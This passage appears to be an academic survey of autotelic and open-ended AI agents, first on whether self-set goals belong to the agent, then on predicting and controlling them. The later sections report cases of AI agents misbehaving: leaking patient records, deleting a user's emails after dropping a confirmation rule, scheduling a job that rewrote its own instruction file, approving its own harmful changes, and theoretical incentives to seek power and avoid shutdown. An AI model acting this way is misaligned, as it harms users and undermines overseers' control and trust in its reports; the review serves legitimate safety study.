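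Habits might also let machines meet a version of the requirement. In a 2000 experiment, Di Paolo simulated robots that moved towards a light. Their neural networks rewired themselves whenever a neuron's activity left a set range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first moved away from the light, but many later adapted and approached it again, although he had not selected them for coping with swapped sensors. He suggested that machines built on this principle might come to preserve their own habits. However, Di Paolo had chosen the range himself. The designer's influence had moved from the task to the conditions for stability, and it is unclear why this should be more compatible with autonomy.

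### The argument from origin

A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on a theory of life, is that an autotelic agent's goals belong to its designer, because the designer chose the drive that selects them.

People didn't choose their drives either. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which describes a reasoning system called NARS, divides a system's goals into original and derivative ones. Something else imposes the original goals on the system, and the system produces the derivative goals from them. The paper counts innate human drives as original goals and all other human motives as derivative. If an imposed drive made every derivative goal someone else's, people would have no goals of their own.

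Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), gave this parallel a mathematical form. Let $r$ be a reward function and $A(r)$ an agent that learns from it. The agent lives in an environment $E$, drawn from a distribution $P$, and produces a life history $h$. A separate function $F(h)$ measures how fit that life was in the evolutionary sense. The best reward function in a set $\mathcal{R}$ is

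$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right].$$

The agent learns from $r$ and never needs access to $F$. This mirrors an animal that finds sugar pleasant without knowing anything about reproduction.

In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived in a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness depended on how much it ate. The boxes were empty for the first half of its life and contained food after that. An animal rewarded only for eating had no reason to practise opening boxes before the food arrived. The researchers searched many reward functions and found that the most successful ones also rewarded the animal for opening boxes. These animals kept opening empty boxes early in life, which looks like play, and could use the skill as soon as food appeared.

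The animal found opening boxes rewarding in itself, but selection favoured that reward because opening boxes helped the animal get food later. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that no sharp boundary separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. Rewards differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Eating contributes directly and playing with boxes indirectly, but selection can favour a reward for either. Likewise, calling a robot's drive "intrinsic" doesn't show that the drive is the robot's own.

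The parallel between drives and evolved rewards is good but incomplete. Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function, chose the set of possible rewards and ran the search, so their simulated animal had designers too. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto intend the framework to explain the origin of rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves unspecified. It explains how selection could produce curiosity, but it does not settle whether a curious animal's goals are its own.

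A defender of the argument from origin must therefore accept that people have no goals of their own either, or find a relevant difference between people and machines.

### Reflecting on a drive and rejecting it

One proposed difference is that people can object to their own drives. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to determine what he does. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. On his account, people act freely when they act on the desires they want to act on.

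Goal GAN and CURIOUS are at most wantons. Each has a rule about goals, but nothing in the program evaluates it. A hierarchy of motives isn't enough for reflection. Luck and colleagues report that Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, described second-order motives that generate new motives or settle conflicts between them. Learning progress has a similar function in CURIOUS, but the robot has no preference about whether learning progress should guide it.

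Language-model agents are harder to judge. A model can read the prompt sentence that describes it as curious and write that it would rather explore less. This would be weak evidence that it rejects the drive if it wrote the opposite in the next run, or if the remark had no effect on what it did. In Voyager, such a remark also couldn't change the drive, because GPT-4 can't edit the prompt. A person who rejects a desire can at least try to resist it, for example by avoiding places where it tends to arise.

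Liu and van der Schaar give a similar reply to the argument from origin. They accept that people start every artificial agent off, but ask who makes the decisions that shape its learning afterwards. By this test, Voyager is partly autonomous. It keeps track of what it can do and plans what to learn next, but its designers fixed the method by which it learns. Their answer allows for more degrees of autonomy than Frankfurt's, since an agent can control some parts of its learning and not others.

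Reflection is a real difference between adults and present systems, but it doesn't save the argument from origin, because people don't choose the sources of their second-order desires either. A person may reject their own ambition because of a religious upbringing, for example, and they chose neither. Frankfurt accepted this and held that it makes no difference how a person came to have the desires they identify with. On his view, a machine that reflected on its drive and endorsed it could be as free as a person, even if an engineer had designed both the drive and the capacity to reflect, because its freedom would depend on how it works now.

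Frankfurt's standard also excludes very young children, whom he classed as wantons. But a toddler's game may still be the toddler's own in an ordinary sense, so having a goal of one's own seems to require less than governing oneself.

### Intention and manipulation

The other proposed difference is that designers have intentions and evolution doesn't. Castelfranchi, in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, describes evolutionary functions as effects that help to preserve the behaviour that produced them, usually without anyone intending or understanding them. A child's curiosity has only this kind of function, as a heart does, whereas a robot's curiosity has a purpose that its designer intended, as a hammer does.

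The philosopher Alfred Mele describes cases that test whether such intentions matter. In one from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight, without her knowledge, so that she has Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and endorses doing so on reflection. They satisfy Frankfurt's condition equally well, but only Ann seems autonomous in this respect. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

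This is a serious problem for the view that only the present matters, but it doesn't apply easily to a new robot. The brainwashing replaced values Beth already had and bypassed her ability to assess the new ones. When Colas and colleagues first wrote the drive for CURIOUS, the robot had no earlier values to override. Beth's case would be relevant if someone later replaced the drive of an agent that had formed commitments and could examine them.

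Mele's zygote case, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is closer to designing a robot. In a universe where earlier events determine all later ones, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, and he had no values before the goddess made him that she could have overridden. Many readers feel he isn't free when he performs the act. Mele leaves the matter open, since it is hard to say how Ernie differs from someone born in the usual way in the same universe.

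Suppose chance had assembled the same egg. Ernie would have the same thoughts, make the same choices and be equally able to reflect on them. If he is free in that case but not in the original one, then the goddess takes away his freedom without changing anything about him or his life. That is hard to believe, so her intention seems a poor reason to deny him autonomy. Someone who still thinks the original Ernie isn't free has reason to doubt that the other Ernie is free, or anyone else whose choices are determined by earlier events.

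Sheepdogs provide a less fanciful case. For generations, people have deliberately bred them to want to herd. If a breeder's intention were enough to make a drive someone else's, then herding would belong to the breeder, while a wolf's urge to hunt would belong to the wolf. Breeders do benefit from the herding, but it is the dog that is keen to do it. (This does assume that the dog wants something, which is much less certain of a robot.)

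Designers of autotelic agents also have less specific intentions than the goddess, who had a particular act in mind. Florensa and colleagues, for example, left the system to set the individual targets.

The engineer's power to rewrite the drive raises a different objection. Someone may count this power as a loss of autonomy even if the engineer never uses it. But the power exists now, so the objection no longer concerns where the drive came from. It would apply equally to a robot that evolved by accident and fell into the hands of an engineer. (How much control the power provides in practice is a separate matter.)

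### Facts and definitions

People who fully agree on how CURIOUS works can still disagree about whether it is autonomous. The table separates the questions they could settle by examining a system from those that depend on what they mean by autonomy.

| Question | Answer for the systems so far | Fact or meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the drive guide actions as well as the choice of goals? | Yes in Steels's agents, only through training in CURIOUS | Fact |
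| Can the part that acts turn down a goal that serves none of its own? | Not in Goal GAN or CURIOUS | Fact |
| Does the system's own history give it new goals? | Yes in LMA3, while in CURIOUS it only affects the choice among existing ones | Fact |
| Does failure threaten the system's existence? | No | Fact |
| Can the system reject its drive and change what it does as a result? | Not in Goal GAN or CURIOUS, and uncertain for language-model agents | Fact |
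| Is a built-in drive the agent's own? | Luck and d'Inverno accept that it can be, enactive critics don't | Meaning |
| Does autonomy require self-maintenance or reflection? | The enactive critics require the former and Frankfurt the latter | Meaning |

The definitions serve different purposes. Luck and d'Inverno wanted to specify software, and their definition usefully separates a program that waits for orders from one that generates its own goals. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo wanted to explain what living things have that robots lack, so a definition that included the factory robot would be useless to them. The two groups can agree that the robot generates goals and that it doesn't maintain itself the way a cell does.

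Some enactive critics also make an empirical claim. If Roli and colleagues are right, no algorithm will ever invent certain kinds of goal, however its designers write the drive. A program that kept finding uses for objects beyond anything in its training data would be evidence against them, although it would be hard to establish what the training data contained.

Researchers could also test whether a language model can reject its drive by letting the island agents of Cloos and colleagues edit the file that describes them as curious. They could watch whether the agents ever changed the file, gave a reason connected to what had happened to them, and kept to the change when someone restored the old text. A single edit would be weak evidence, since a model might change the file just because the prompt mentioned that it could. If an agent defended the same change for the same reason across many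 runs, it would have a better claim to autonomy on Frankfurt's account. This result would not sway the enactive critics, because the agent would still exist whichever version of the file it kept.

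## What a fixed drive lets a designer predict and control

A designer who knows an agent's drive may still have little idea what the agent will do, because the agent's possible goals depend on its goal space. The learning-progress drive in CURIOUS gives a robot at a table with two cubes only a few things to practise. The same drive would let an agent with a web browser and a bank account practise almost anything, including chess, forging invoices and breaking into other people's computers. The designer can still predict that the agent will drop each goal once it stops getting better at it.

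Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers can expect behaviour that earns high reward because the reward function is fixed, but open-ended systems, they say, lack such a stabilising objective. This argument applies only partly to autotelic agents, because their drive is fixed even when the goals it favours keep changing.

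Sheth and colleagues take their definition of open-endedness from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It involves an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the product at time $T$ after watching until time $t$. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable:

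$$\text{novel: } \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

$$\text{learnable: } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \ \text{ whenever } t<t'<T.$$

Novelty means that some later product will always be harder to predict from what the observer knows now. Learnability means that an observer who keeps watching predicts better than one who has stopped. A designer should therefore expect more from continued monitoring than from a single inspection before release. Sheth and colleagues make the same point about safety, since a system whose products look harmless today may later produce something unacceptably risky. But Hughes and colleagues note that people eventually forget earlier products, after which further watching no longer helps them.

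Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, attribute much of the difficulty to the designer's influence being indirect, like that of someone regulating an economy. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, which includes avoiding harm, from the explicit incentives the program optimises and the incentives the resulting agents develop. Evolution's explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want sex and use birth control. Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for.

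### Limiting the goals

A bounded goal space gives the firmest guarantee about which goals an agent can pursue. The ant in Goal GAN can only aim to bring its body to a position, whatever its drive. But the guarantee doesn't cover how the ant gets there. It would walk through a vase to reach a corner, because the success test checks only its position. Forestier and colleagues' robot arm sometimes moved one joystick while aiming at the other, which helped it learn but would be dangerous if the joystick it wasn't aiming at controlled a crane.

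A program can surprise people even within a closed set of rules. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which learned to play Go partly by playing against itself. Its aim was always to win, yet it made moves that professionals would rarely consider, and it kept finding new ways to win after people had learned from the old ones.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark for avoiding unwanted behaviour, in which a program must discover as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. This is difficult for a system that learns by trial and error, because it would have to recognise a bad option before testing it.

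A narrow goal space also limits what the agent can learn. AdA, an agent trained on games in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion task variants. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty of its behaviour still began to level off after about a month of training, partly because the tasks were not rich enough and partly because its network was too small. Designers who want more invention can let the agent write its goals in language or code, but then they lose most of the guarantee.

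People can also guide an agent by describing outcomes or suggesting goals. Sigaud and colleagues think an agent that decided everything for itself, without regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so they propose influencing which goals an agent represents and how it samples them. But leaving a goal out of the descriptions doesn't rule it out. IMAGINE's partner never described plants growing, and the agent set itself that goal anyway.

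Sigaud and colleagues also describe a more direct method, Help Me Explore, for an agent that arranges five blocks. A tutor program records the arrangements the agent has discovered. It suggests one at the edge of this record and, if the agent succeeds, another one block move beyond it. The agent remembers both and practises them later by itself. Having the tutor suggest a moderate share of the goals worked better than having it suggest none or all of them.

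This agent pursues every suggestion immediately. Sigaud and colleagues consider that unrealistic and want future agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own, with some agents more teachable than others, as with children. This would make the agents more like children but harder to control, because they could reject a tutor's suggestion, even one to stop.

OMNI's filter for interesting tasks offers little protection against harmful ones, because a task can be both. For example, a language model might rate picking a lock as very interesting. The designer could also have the model rate harm, but those ratings would be no easier to predict than its ratings of interest. OMNI also gives rejected tasks a small weight, which is acceptable when they are dull, but dangerous tasks would need to be excluded entirely.

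### Constraints in a prompt

Voyager's prompt forbids it to build shelters. Such rules are easy to write, but they work only if the model follows them. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language-model agents in scenarios where nobody requested anything harmful and the system worked properly. In one illustration, a doctor at an overwhelmed hospital is waiting for summaries of patient records, and the agent sends the records to an outside service to save time.

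A language model judged the agents' reasoning and actions, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's. They found risky behaviour across the models, and safety instructions in the prompt had unstable or limited effects. The persona assigned in the prompt strongly influenced how often an agent misbehaved. These results are a reason to test a safety rule together with the sentence that makes an agent curious, although the agents in this study did not invent their own goals.

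A prompt can also lose or gain rules. Sheth and colleagues report two incidents involving OpenClaw, a language-model agent. In one, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting, but the program dropped this instruction when it compressed the agent's full working memory. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file guiding its behaviour, and people noticed two weeks later. A drive written in a file, like that of the island agents, is therefore fixed only if the agent can't edit the file and the program never drops the drive from the prompt.

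### When the agent grades its own work

Designers also need to know whether an agent is reaching its goals. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Park and Choi describe a web service whose agent approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated over about six weeks, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

To study the problem under controlled conditions, Park and Choi had an agent edit a website to increase signups from simulated visitors. The agent made six changes per run, and the program undid any change that the evaluator rejected. The researchers compared three evaluators, running each three times. The site started with about 33 signups.

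| Basis for keeping a change | Changes kept out of 6 | Kept changes that brought no gain or did harm | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 2.7 | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes either brought no gain or reduced signups. In one run where it judged itself, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It also approved the next three, which included a testimonial and other evidence of satisfied customers, but these lowered signups to 91.

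Even with the information that decorative additions could do harm, the stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It did much better on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that it could check in the files. It accepted no useless changes on that task, while half of the changes the agent approved for itself were useless. The model's mistakes on the first task therefore seem to come mainly from a lack of information about how visitors responded.

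This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on preferences that the researchers wrote for the simulated visitors. When the agent removed email verification, signups rose, which counted as an improvement even though the stronger model had reasonably objected that the change would just add unverified accounts. An external test controls only what it measures, and Absolute Zero's interpreter likewise couldn't detect the passage about outsmarting humans in the model's reasoning.

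Park and Choi set the agent's overall aim, so it was not autotelic. But the formula for learning progress implies that a bad success test could mislead an autotelic agent in two ways. If the test accepts every attempt, competence is always 1 and progress is always 0, so the agent treats the goal as mastered without having learned it. If the agent gets better at producing failures that the test accepts, its measured competence rises, and the drive leads it to practise those failures more.

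### Broad competence and power

A drive for broad competence raises another worry. Money, tools and freedom of movement help with many goals, so an agent that wants to be able to reach many goals may have a reason to collect them and to avoid being switched off. Some researchers dismiss this as attributing human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument doesn't depend on such instincts. They define the power of a state $s$ as

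$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V^*_R$ is the highest expected discounted reward any policy can achieve from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

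Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with no options, so policies that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid it. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments, but real agents are rarely optimal. The researchers expect their main conclusions to apply more widely but have not shown this.

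Coverage, the average competence that Florensa and colleagues wanted to maximise, resembles power because both are averages over many goals. The comparison appears in neither paper, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose each reward function equals 1 in a single goal state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can remain in any state it reaches. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the power of a state becomes the average chance of reaching a goal from there with the best possible policy. This equals the coverage of a perfect goal-conditioned policy that starts in that state and has no time limit.

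Coverage improves when the policy gets better at reaching goals from a given start, whereas an agent gains power by moving to a state with more options. An agent trained on one goal per episode from a fixed start has no reason to seek such states. Suppose it starts between two one-way doors, with two of its ten goals behind the left door and eight behind the right. It can go left for a goal there without losing access to the goals on the right, because the program returns it to the start for the next goal. It can therefore reach full coverage without preferring the room with more options, and being switched off between episodes doesn't reduce its reward.

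The comparison holds better if the program never returns the agent to the start and rewards the policy for the total number of goals it reaches. Suppose the first goal is on the left and the program picks later goals at random. Going left reaches the first goal and an average of 0.2 of each later goal. Going right misses the first goal but reaches an average of 0.8 of each later one. With two later goals, the totals are 1.4 for left and 1.6 for right, so the best policy gives up its current goal to be able to reach more of the possible later ones.

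Besides a persistent environment, this incentive requires some part of the agent to take later goals into account, whether because of its training reward or its prompt. A policy rewarded only for its current goal would still go left. An agent that considers later goals would value options directly, while Turner and colleagues' theorems show only that most reward functions favour them. An agent driven by learning progress would value a narrower set of options, since goals it has already mastered would add nothing.

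Voyager is fairly close to this case because it keeps its possessions from one task to the next. But it is prompted to seek rare resources and better equipment, so its collecting them is not evidence that the incentive arose by itself. Having more options also doesn't necessarily mean taking them from people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower others.

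### Whether to build open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI has to be open-ended, because training on larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce a system that keeps making discoveries. They want people to guide the system towards discoveries that humans can understand and benefit from. They also expect open-ended discovery to help people manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies develop institutions to govern increasingly capable people.

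Sheth and colleagues accept that open-endedness could have large benefits but want safety research to come before further development and deployment. They argue that existing safety methods mostly assume a fixed objective and a model that stays the same after testing, and they call for oversight and constraints that adapt as the system changes.

Ecoffet and colleagues are less certain and make few firm recommendations. They imagine one society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything, which might spread dangerous discoveries, and another where a central agency controls research, which might lead to very few discoveries. People could intervene in an open-ended system by selecting among its products, changing its incentives or stopping it, but constant oversight would take a lot of human time. A learned model of human preferences could do some of this work, though designers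 would then have to trust that model as well.

They also suggest running a system for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. This would directly measure how well designers can predict a system's goals from its drive and history so far.

Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether agents should always stay close to the incentives that produced them. Much of what people value, including love and justice, goes beyond what evolution selected for. An agent that departed from its drive might therefore become better or worse, and a designer who prevented any departure would rule out both outcomes.

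In 2025, Bengio and others instead proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Such a system would have no self-set goals to control. But Hughes and colleagues argue that an open-ended system must test and revise its explanations against a source of evidence. A Scientist AI could meet this requirement if people carried out the experiments, but it could then make discoveries only as fast as people could work.
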